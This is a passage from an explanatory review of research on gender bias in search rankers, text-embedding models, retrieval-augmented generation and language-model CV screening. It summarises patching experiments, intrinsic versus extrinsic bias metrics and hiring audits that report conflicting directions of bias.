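Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version usually scored highest, and the male version usually scored above the female one. The drop in score from neutral to male was strongly correlated with the drop from neutral to female (0.83 to 0.89, depending on the model). Much of the effect therefore comes from mentioning any gender, and the preference for men is a smaller, additional effect.

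The way such a model processes a document helps explain where these differences arise. The model first looks up a fixed vector for each word, called an input embedding. The vectors then pass through six or twelve layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from some words to others, in proportions that differ between heads. Finally, the model produces one vector for the whole document. Three of the five models use the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which contains information from the other words, and two average the vectors of all the words.

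Activation patching finds the parts that matter by copying values from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the version of the document that scores lower, and record the score.
2. Run it on the version that scores higher, and save the values inside the model.
3. Run the lower-scoring version again, but replace one internal value with the saved value from the other version, and see how far the score rises.

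Chen and colleagues measure the effect as

effect = (patched score − low score) / √(1 + (high score − low score)²)

Suppose the female version scores 70, the male version scores 72, and replacing one value raises the female version to 71.5. The effect is 1.5 / √5, or 0.67. If the two versions had scored 70 and 70.2, closing the gap completely would give only 0.20. The formula keeps documents with very small gaps from dominating the results.

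Replacing the gendered words had an effect from the first layer, so the signal is already present in the input embeddings. Chen and colleagues connect this with earlier findings of gender bias in word vectors, but the design of the test makes this effect almost certain. The two versions differ only in their gendered words, so any difference in score must come from those words. The result would be the same if the model treated "man" and "woman" differently for a reason unrelated to stereotypes.

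In the later layers, the effect moves from the gendered words to the marker in models that use the marker, but stays with the gendered words in models that average. Chen and colleagues then used a related method, path patching, which changes only what one part of the model sends to another. In the two models they describe most fully, five of the 72 attention heads carried most of the signal, all in the last two layers. The same heads carried it whether the comparison was male with female, male with neutral or female with neutral. The exception among the five models was MiniLM, where the effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

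As a check, they replaced the output of these heads with its average over all the documents. The gaps between versions shrank, most of all between male and female. But some of the largest gaps between neutral and gendered versions did not change. In those documents, the neutral word was also in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the word "partner" on a page matches a query word, while "boyfriend" or "girlfriend" would not.

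The heads therefore carry signals about word matching as well as gender. They also paid more attention to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. A bi-encoder processes the document separately from the query, so the heads can't be comparing the two directly. They may be collecting the words that best sum up the document, which are often the words people search for. Either way, switching the heads off to remove the gender signal would probably damage the search results too.

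Chen and colleagues always compared the lower-scoring version of each document with the higher-scoring one, whichever gender that was, and did not separate queries with a male stereotype from queries with a female one, so the preference for male versions could be a general tilt towards men. They also compared versions of the same document, so the experiment does not show how often the difference in score would rank one page above a different page.

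### Newer embedding models

A text-embedding model turns a passage into one vector. Many current systems use one to find documents for a language model to read before it answers, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested the embedding model GTE-base with 145 questions that have both male and female answers, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" They scored the top result as 1 if it was about a woman and −1 if it was about a man.

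The average was −0.25, so men's share of the top results exceeded women's by 25 percentage points. The documents came from Wikipedia, and the score includes any male skew in that collection. The same model started at −0.52 on a different collection that Kim and colleagues used for validation, so the score cannot depend on the embedding model alone.

When Kim and colleagues asked six language models the same questions without documents, the scores ranged from −0.51 to −0.67. The embedding model's results were therefore less skewed than the names the language models gave. Like Rank Bias, this test measures male skew, not stereotypes.

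In *Towards FairRAG* (2026), the gender balance of the generated answers closely followed that of the retrieved documents for every ranking method tested.

Languages with grammatical gender allow a simple swap test, because many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" for a teacher in German. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compared the lists of matching jobs that embedding models returned for the two forms. The lists differed for every model, generally most in German, where the models were also worst at the task. This shows that gender affects the ranking, but not necessarily through a stereotype, since one form may have been less common in a model's training data.

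*Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied a sentence-level version of WEAT to two models that match people, skills and jobs. It found significant associations between gender and occupation in all but one result. Like WEAT, the test measures associations in the vectors and does not show whether they affect rankings.

### Large language models as rankers

Search systems now also use large language models to decide the final order of candidate results. *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of their fairness. According to the survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), both the language models and the older neural rankers in that test favoured queries associated with women. This is the reverse of the 2020 result, although the two studies used different tests.

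Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, tested six newer rankers on Wikipedia articles. Three of them write out their reasoning before they judge an article, and three do not. Each reordered the top 500 articles from a first search. The fairness score was

fairness = 1 − d(attention each group gets, attention it should get)

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. The attention a group should get is the average of its share of the relevant articles and its share of the world's population. The score is 1 when the two sets of percentages match exactly.

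No ranker changed the score meaningfully. It stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, while the relevance of the results varied widely, and statistical tests confirmed that every ranker's score was within 0.05 of its starting list's score. Reasoning made no clear difference. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the rankers learned only to judge relevance, and that nothing led them to take into account who an article was about.

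This null result is weaker evidence about gender than it looks. The main score combines eight attributes, including geography, the age of the article and even alphabetical order, so a change in gender balance could easily go unnoticed. A margin of 0.05 is also wide. Suppose there are only two groups and women should get 40% of the attention. A list that gives them 20% still scores 0.965 (with logarithms to base 2), only 0.035 below a perfect match.

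Samuel and colleagues also report gender separately, for a starting list made up almost entirely of relevant articles. Their figures multiply fairness by relevance, so dividing by relevance gives a gender fairness score of roughly 0.98 for the starting list and between 0.90 and 0.98 for the six rankers. Most of the rankers seem to have moved the gender balance somewhat further from its target, but the score does not indicate which gender gained.

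On present evidence, text about men often gets more space in search results, but it is not clear that newer rankers generally add to the imbalance. Some do, others leave it roughly as it was in the results from BM25 or the first search, and at least one study found a preference for text about women.

### Using language models to detect the bias

Part of the disagreement may come from classifying passages by counting gendered words. Mousavian and colleagues give the example of a passage about a nine-year-old patient and "his mother", who has trouble managing her sons' hair. The passage counts as neutral under this method because it contains both male and female words, although the patient is a boy. The researchers therefore asked five language models to label passages as male, female or neutral.

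To test the labels, they collected human ones for 893 passages from the Bing collection. Three people judged each passage, and the majority decided. The result was 636 neutral passages, 144 male and 113 female. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right 71% of the time, so accuracy alone is misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

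The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, agreed with the human labels on 81.5% of the passages. Chance would produce about 57% agreement, so κ is (0.815 − 0.568) / (1 − 0.568), or 0.57. GPT-4o had a κ of 0.46, and a word-counting method that only separated neutral passages from gendered ones had a κ of 0.39.

GPT-4o did much better on Grep-BiasIR, with a κ of 0.86. That task is easier because the gender was deliberately written into each document. Real passages are less clear, and people disagree about them too: agreement among the human judges was 0.575 on a similar scale.

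The best model thus agrees with the majority about as well as the judges agreed with one another, but its score depends heavily on the prompt. Llama's κ was 0.22 with no example in the prompt, 0.57 with one and 0.28 with three. Mousavian and colleagues could identify the best prompt only by checking it against the human labels, so a researcher without such labels should expect lower agreement.

The models also make different mistakes. On Grep-BiasIR documents that contain a stereotype, GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of those about women and 87% of those about men. Mixtral, another of the five, correctly labelled 63% and 76%. A ranker could therefore look more or less skewed towards men depending on which language model labels the documents.

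## Does a biased language model make a biased tool?

In the news-ranking audit, rankers built on the same Google News vectors differed widely in how much they reinforced stereotypes. This is a reason to doubt that a more stereotyped model makes a more biased search engine or CV filter, which researchers often assume when they use tests such as WEAT.

Researchers call bias intrinsic when they measure it inside a model, and extrinsic when they measure it in the output of a tool built on the model. A vector for "nurse" that lies closer to "she" than to "he" is an example of intrinsic bias. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of extrinsic bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer.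 A biased system picks the nurse, but correctly picks the farmer when the sentence has "he" instead.

WinoBias, a standard set of 3,160 sentences, tests for this kind of error. Its usual score is

bias = accuracy on stereotyped sentences − accuracy on anti-stereotyped sentences

A system that gets 80% of the stereotyped sentences right and 65% of the others has a bias of 15 percentage points.

### Making word vectors more and less biased

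Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no research that had confirmed a link between the two kinds of bias, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version. To test the link, they made word vectors more or less biased in two ways. First, they deleted sentences from the training text, never more than 5% of it. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and deleting some like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Second, they moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse.

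They then used the altered vectors to build a coreference system for English and hate speech detectors for English and Spanish. They used two training methods, word2vec and fastText, and trained hundreds of models in all. For each one they compared the WEAT score with the gap in the tool's performance between groups.

No relationship held in every setting. In coreference, more biased word2vec vectors tended to produce more biased systems, with a moderate correlation, but fastText showed no significant correlation. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. For one measure, the share of hateful tweets the detector caught, the correlation was moderately positive when the team moved finished vectors and moderately negative when they edited the text. In Spanish, no setting gave a positive correlation for gender.

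A detector's bias was hard to predict even when its vectors were unaltered. A detector using fastText vectors trained on English tweets was 10 points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but one using word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets was 4 points less precise for hate speech aimed at men.

### The same words in both tests

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measure had mostly tested different stereotypes. One of the WEAT lists compares maths with the arts, while WinoBias is about doctors and secretaries. They therefore ran WEAT on the words from the extrinsic test itself, such as the WinoBias occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". They repeated the experiment on 45 sets of vectors for each setting and found these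 correlations:

| Extrinsic test | WEAT with matching words | WEAT with its usual gender lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech aimed at men or women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words produced a very strong correlation for coreference, where there had been almost none, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a coreference system has to link an occupation with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a hateful word alone does not make a tweet hate speech.

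The two columns of the coreference result differ in how the vectors were altered as well as in the words used for the WEAT test. In the matched experiment, Katô and Miyao altered the vectors using the WinoBias occupations and words close to them. In the other, they altered words related to careers, maths, science and the arts. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that changing an occupation's gender lean changes how a coreference system treats that occupation. It is weaker evidence that a WEAT score can predict the bias of a tool built on unaltered vectors. Even vectors with a matched WEAT score of zero produced systems with a gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

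If an intrinsic test is more predictive for tools that work like it, WEAT-like measures should predict the behaviour of an embedding-based ranker better than that of a neural ranker, because the embedding-based ranker relies on cosine similarity, as WEAT does.

### What fine-tuning adds

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Bias can come from these examples as well as from pre-training. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two sources using RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

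In one of their tasks, RoBERTa had to work out a person's occupation from an online biography. The data held more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. For intrinsic bias, they measured how strongly the model favoured "she" over "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse" before fine-tuning. For extrinsic bias, they calculated for each occupation

ratio = share of women's biographies classified correctly / share of men's biographies classified correctly

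The classifier recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Steed and colleagues then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, by removing gender associations from its vectors to varying degrees, adding random noise, or skipping pre-training. The language model's intrinsic bias changed a great deal, but the classifier's bias hardly changed. The classifier still favoured male surgeons at every level of removal. At the strongest level, the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.96 with the original.

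In the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a correlation of 0.43, probably because both the biographies and the web text used to train RoBERTa associate many of the same jobs with women. Steed and colleagues found that the make-up of the biographies explained most of this relationship. When women's share of an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher.

Balancing the biographies should therefore have helped, but it had little effect. An experiment on detecting toxic comments may explain why. The classifier tended to flag harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Removing every comment with such words from the fine-tuning data left the pre-trained model's pattern of bias almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). In a model with no pre-training, the same removal almost eliminated the pattern (a correlation of 0.09), but a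 few such comments were enough to give that model the usual bias.

In that task, either source could produce the bias without the other. Someone who corrected only one would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that it had played no part. Neural rankers may behave differently, since balancing the relevance labels made them less biased in the experiment by Bigdeli and colleagues.

Other evidence suggests that reducing bias before fine-tuning can have a lasting effect. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained a model on one task with an added objective that penalised bias. It then replaced the model's final layer and fine-tuned the rest on a new task, with no further correction. Across four tasks, including coreference and occupation prediction, this approach could make the final tool less biased. Such training may change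 more of the network than subtracting gender from its vectors does, which would help explain the different result.

### Names and nationalities in summaries

A system that writes text has more room to add things than a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, studied this with nationality instead of gender. They took Wikipedia biographies of people from 15 countries, changed only the name, and had two fine-tuned models summarise them. When they renamed the French sprinter Antoine Richard "Naoki Tsukahara", the model BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text still described him as French.

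They also gave each pre-trained model only a name and had it complete "[Name] is a citizen of ...". The table compares how often the model named the person's actual country with how often the summaries replaced the stated nationality with one suggested by the name.

| Origin of the name | BART: country guessed from name | BART: false nationality in summary | PEGASUS: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: false nationality in summary |
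|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Across countries, the correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both models. PEGASUS made far fewer errors than BART, apparently because it copies long passages from the article, while BART rephrases more. When Ladhak and colleagues used a version of BART fine-tuned by training only a small set of added parameters, the overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, but Asian names still produced the most errors.

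Only the name changed in each biography, so the name must have triggered the false nationality. Pre-training seems to have determined which names caused errors, while the tool's design seems to have determined how many errors there were. These findings don't establish whether gender stereotypes reach summaries in the same way.

### Prompting instead of retraining

Many people now adapt a language model by writing instructions, called a prompt, and leave the model itself unchanged. No fine-tuning data can then add to its bias or hide it. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four main models, two versions of Llama 3 and one each of Falcon and Mistral, on the WinoBias sentences. They used a single score for both kinds of bias:

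occupation bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female

One study measured intrinsic bias by checking which occupation the model gave the higher probability as the continuation of a sentence. It measured extrinsic bias by presenting the same sentence as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

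This correlation measures the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 percentage points to 10 when the task became a multiple-choice question, though the same occupations still leaned male or female. Both tests also use the same sentences and the same model, which solves the problem of mismatched measures but makes a high correlation much less surprising. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause.

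A prompt can also override the pattern. When the smaller Llama model was told that all members of certain stereotypically female occupations were men, and that all members of certain stereotypically male occupations were women, the correlation became −0.62. In Falcon, it stayed at 0.87.

A high correlation between two versions of one test doesn't show how a model will behave in a different task. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared common bias tests with more realistic uses of language models and found that bias scores in different realistic uses were largely uncorrelated. A model's score on WinoBias, or even in one real application, is therefore a poor substitute for testing it as a ranker.

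### A flower shop in the background

Most bias tests link a stereotyped word directly to a person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether the word still has an effect when it is merely nearby. They collected 124 concepts associated with women or men, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store, and wrote three kinds of prompt:

- direct: "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store."
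- indirect: "Someone walked past a cosmetics store."
- control: a similar sentence with no gendered concept, such as "Someone was walking down the street."

Each prompt then asked for the person's likely gender. The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and eight small open models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the indirect prompts, female-associated concepts raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female concepts, the indirect prompts shifted answers 73% as much as the direct ones.

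The effect also appears in next-word probabilities. In four of the models, an indirect mention raised the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun by 0.66 on average, which almost doubles the odds (e^0.66 = 1.93). A direct mention raised the log-odds by 0.81 on average.

The shift would probably be smaller in a long document, because these prompts push the model to guess and a short sentence contains little other evidence. Still, walking past a flower shop is very weak evidence of anyone's gender. Chen, West and Gonen found a similar effect without any gender stereotype. Mentioning in a prompt that Henry likes koalas influenced what the models gave as Michael's favourite food.

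This matters for retrieval-augmented generation, because each retrieved document adds words to the prompt. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), every model showed more gender bias when it retrieved documents from a stereotyped collection, and less when it retrieved them from an anti-stereotyped one. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that a linear formula could predict the bias of four models' answers from the bias of the documents they received. Both experiments changed the documents and kept the language model fixed, so they show that biased search results can cause biased answers, but not what made the search results biased.

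### Why a missing correlation does not rule out a cause

Suppose that a tool's bias is always equal to the bias of its vectors plus some random noise. The vectors then certainly affect the tool. Across a group of models, the expected correlation is

r = s / √(s² + n²)

where s is the standard deviation of the vectors' bias and n is that of the noise. With invented figures, three groups of models might look like this:

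| Models | s | n | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models, precise measurement | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Similar models, precise measurement | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Varied models, noisy measurement | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

In all three groups, an increase of 0.1 in the vectors' bias adds 0.1 to the tool's bias. The correlation is weak in the second row because the models hardly differ, and in the third because noise hides the effect.

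Both problems occur in practice. Katô and Miyao criticise a 2022 study by Cao and others for comparing 19 language models without debiasing any of them, which may have left too narrow a range of bias. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) illustrates noise with a hypothetical researcher who measures a gender bias of 0.35 in one copy of BERT, and 0.25 after applying a treatment. Another copy, trained from a different random start, might have given different figures. To separate the treatment's effect from chance, the MultiBERTs team trained BERT several times and built five coreference systems on each copy.

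Mismatched concepts can also hide a cause, as the maths and arts lists did in the coreference experiments. An intrinsic test may also detect something that the tool doesn't use. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how easily a classifier could work out people's gender from the vectors for their biographies. Gender was easiest to identify in the final layer of every model, including Jina Embeddings, which many retrieval systems use. They warn that this could affect searches for CVs. But a ranker can encode gender without using it to rank. Some debiasing methods reduced the bias in the model's output while making gender easier to extract from the vectors.

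A correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction. RoBERTa's correlation of 0.43 might have done so if Steed and colleagues had not then altered the model.

### Changing only the training text

The best way to find out whether stereotypes in text cause bias in a tool is to change the text and nothing else. Several studies have done part of this. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of language models built for research, repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with the gendered pronouns swapped. Gender bias fell at every model size, and the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotyped sentences to favouring anti-stereotyped ones. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, which also narrowed the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered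 Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), extra training on gender-swapped Wikipedia sentences sometimes overcorrected, so that BERT linked professions with the opposite gender.

These experiments are strong evidence that pronouns in the training text cause gender associations in the model. Their tests consist mostly of short sentences, though, and none of them measured a ranking. For search, the experiment would have four steps:

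1. Copy a news archive, and swap the gendered words in a random half of the sentences that mention an occupation.
2. Train a model on each version several times, from different random starts.
3. Build the same ranker on every model, with the same relevance labels, and have it search the same unaltered documents.
4. Run a swap test with many men's and women's names, and check how well each ranker finds relevant documents.

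If John's lead over Mary shrinks by clearly more than it varies between random starts, stereotypes in the archive cause part of that lead. If it doesn't shrink, they could still be a cause, because biased relevance labels alone might maintain the lead. Repeating the experiment with balanced labels would test this.

Doing this with word vectors would take fairly little compute. It would combine retraining like Brunet and colleagues' with a ranking audit like Fabris and colleagues', but nobody seems to have done both together.

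## What happens when language models rank job applicants?

When a ranker sorts job applicants, the order can decide who gets an interview. Economists have long tested human employers by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the replies. Researchers have now run the same test on dozens of language models. Some studies find that the models favour men, some that they favour women, and some that the preference depends on the job.

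### Hiring software before language models

The best-known biased hiring tool was trained on CVs, not news articles. Citing five people familiar with the project, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 that gave applicants one to five stars. Amazon had received the CVs over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). In 2015 it emerged that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

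Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", which an applicant might use in naming a women's college or organisation. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that Amazon edited the tool to treat such words as neutral, but abandoned it by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the tool would learn to discriminate in some other way. The tool was trained on Amazon's own past applications, so it could have learned to prefer men without any stereotypes from news articles.

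*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018) examined Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, three systems that recruiters were using. In searches for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, women ranked slightly lower than men with similar visible qualifications. Controlled experiments indicated that the sites did not use a candidate's gender directly, so the gap presumably came from other details in the CVs.

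De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) created the collection of online biographies that Steed and colleagues later used. In *Bias in Bios*, they found that classifiers tended to identify women's occupations less reliably than men's in fields with few women. Removing names and pronouns narrowed this gap but did not close it.

### Real CVs with different names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, ran the experiment that comes closest to the example of John and Mary. They used 554 real CVs and 571 real job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations from chief executives to school teachers. The job description served as the query and the CVs as the documents:

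1. They put a name at the top of each CV. The first names came from a set of 120 associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. The last name was always Williams, which is common among both Black and white Americans.
2. They added a short instruction to each job description, telling the model to retrieve CVs that met the requirements. There were ten versions of this instruction.
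3. A text-embedding model turned both texts into vectors, and the CVs with the highest cosine similarity to the job description made the shortlist.
4. A statistical test checked whether the groups appeared on the shortlists equally often.

The gender comparison consisted of 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations, according to the Brookings summary *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the other 37%. In the tests for race, White names were favored in 85.1% and Black names in 8.6%.

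These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants. The 51.9% means that men did better in 14 of the 27 tests, but it does not show by how much. The experiment involved more than three million comparisons between CVs and job descriptions, so even a small difference could be statistically significant.

A small difference can still matter because the CVs were nearly tied. On average, a CV from the right occupation had a cosine similarity only 0.0437 higher than one from the wrong occupation. The differences among CVs from the right occupation may well be even smaller, so a name could change their order.

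The preference for men looks more like a general bias than a stereotype about particular jobs, because the disparities did not necessarily match the make-up of the workforce. Models that followed stereotypes would probably rank women's names high for human resources jobs, where 76.5% of American workers are women, and low for engineering jobs, where 15.4% are women.

CVs with Black men's names did worst, losing to other groups in up to 100% of tests. Wilson and Caliskan report that the gender differences came largely from a preference for Black women over Black men, while white women and white men had much more similar results. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because it should put women ahead. The study used more than one set of names, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

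### What a name tells a model besides gender

Length was one of two features of the text that had a large effect on these results. Shortening the CVs increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. An increase is expected from the arithmetic for student web pages, where the name counts for more when there is less other text.

The results also depended on how often the names occur in text. Wilson and Caliskan chose some names so that the white ones were more frequent than the Black ones, in proportion to the two groups' shares of the US population. Changing how they matched frequencies could reverse the result for race, so that most tests favored Black names instead of white ones. Much of the apparent effect of race may therefore be an effect of how common a name is.

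Language models also process unfamiliar names differently. They first split rare words into pieces, so a common name may be one piece and a rare name three. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) includes a set of 60 names for testing retrieval models. In that set, 16 of the 18 Black-associated names had more than one piece, compared with 8 of the 18 white-associated names. The paper's design includes a control that replaces "Emily" with an invented name such as "Zephyrox". If this changes the score as much as replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" does, the change for "Lakisha" is poor evidence that the model is responding to race.

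*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) swaps names between groups and, as a further control, swaps one white woman's name for another of similar frequency. If a ranker reorders the CVs just as much after this second swap, it is unstable, which is a problem for applicants but a different one from gender bias.

### CVs that language models write and score

Job applicants now use language models to write CVs, and employers use them to read CVs. *Automating inequality?*, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested both steps. It appeared on 16 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The research began at Bocconi University in Italy. Elass (2024) registered the design there more than two years before the study appeared, in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan was to tell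 a model that a job seeker was a woman or a man, or to leave gender out. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. They wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 per occupation for each model.

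The CVs for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers then deleted names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, and trained a classifier on the remaining words. It correctly guessed whether a CV was for a woman or a man 81% of the time. Deleting names from these CVs would therefore not hide the applicant's gender from a ranking model.

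When the models scored the CVs, the average difference between women and men was close to zero. It was not zero within every group of occupations:

| Occupations | Women's scores compared with men's |
|---|---|
| At most 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| More than 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| All 98 | Almost no difference |

In a simulation for the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to be shortlisted. A gap in shortlisting can be wider than the gap in scores because many applicants score close to the cut-off. In a hypothetical example, men average 75 and women 73 (2.7% lower), scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and everyone above 80 is shortlisted. About 31% of the men and 24% of the women would be shortlisted.

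The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the gender label. The models scored the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, so the wording cannot be the whole cause, though it also had an effect of its own. A woman's score could therefore drop a little because of how a model worded her CV, and a little further because of her stated gender.

The models also suggested salaries, and when given the applicant's gender, they suggested 1.6% less for women on average. On a monthly salary of $5,000, the gap is about $79, and in occupations with especially large pay gaps it could reach about $186.

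The experiment used English-language material and took the US labour market as its reference, and no real employer rejected anyone. It shows how current models treat such CVs but does not measure how many women have lost interviews.

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Guilbeault and others found a related problem with age. According to Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT made up CVs in which women were younger and less experienced than men, and it gave older men higher ratings, even when it started from the same information. Because of this invented gap, a ranker that gives weight to experience, as most employers would want, would place the women lower even if it did not use gender.

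### Studies in which models favour women

By 2024, other researchers were finding bias in favour of women, the opposite of what the Amazon case had suggested. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported "reverse gender hiring bias and overdebiasing" in models that scored CVs. In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs. Women got higher scores than comparable men overall, but Black men got lower ones. Wilson and Caliskan's results also showed a disadvantage for Black men.

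In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs couldn't favor either gender. All 22 models chose the candidate with the woman's name more often.

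*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked thirteen models for a yes or no on each CV and calculated

gender gap = % of men accepted − % of women accepted

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Those figures imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the name made no difference in roughly 95% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.03) and GPT-5.4-mini (+0.11) had no measurable gap. The other models favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku the most (−5.80), followed by DeepSeek-V3.1 (−2.12).

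The widest study is by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. It covers 29 models and 177 occupations, which together account for nearly half of US employment. Each candidate had a profile with measured qualifications and an explicitly stated gender, race and disability status. The result for gender is

log discrimination ratio = ln (hiring rate for women / hiring rate for men)

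The average for instruction-following models was 0.119, where zero means equal treatment. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, these models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. Being a woman had about the same effect as an additional year of education. All of these models favoured women. In the experiments with human employers that the study uses for comparison, women had a 4% advantage.

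There are too many of these studies, covering too many different models, to dismiss their results as a fluke. On this evidence, language models have no general bias against women in hiring, but they have no general bias against men either. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real Indian job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most of the models tended to choose men, especially for better-paid jobs. Women's share of callbacks ranged from 1.4% to 87.3%, depending on the model.

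### Averaging over occupations

One explanation for the conflict is that opposite biases cancel out. Here is an invented case in which 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 30 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Receptionist | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Both | 55 | 55 | 1.00 |

The tool favours one gender for each job, but the combined figure across jobs is equal for men and women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. A study would find a bias against women if it covered many male-dominated jobs, but no bias if its mix of jobs was balanced.

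This explanation is probably right for some of the studies, and it fits Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, whose models gave women fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in female-dominated ones. It can't explain the result from Wang, Shen and Thaler. Their 177 occupations are a broader mix than the 98 in the PNAS study, yet women were 13% ahead on average. Women's advantage in their data was larger in better-paid occupations, the opposite of what Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found.

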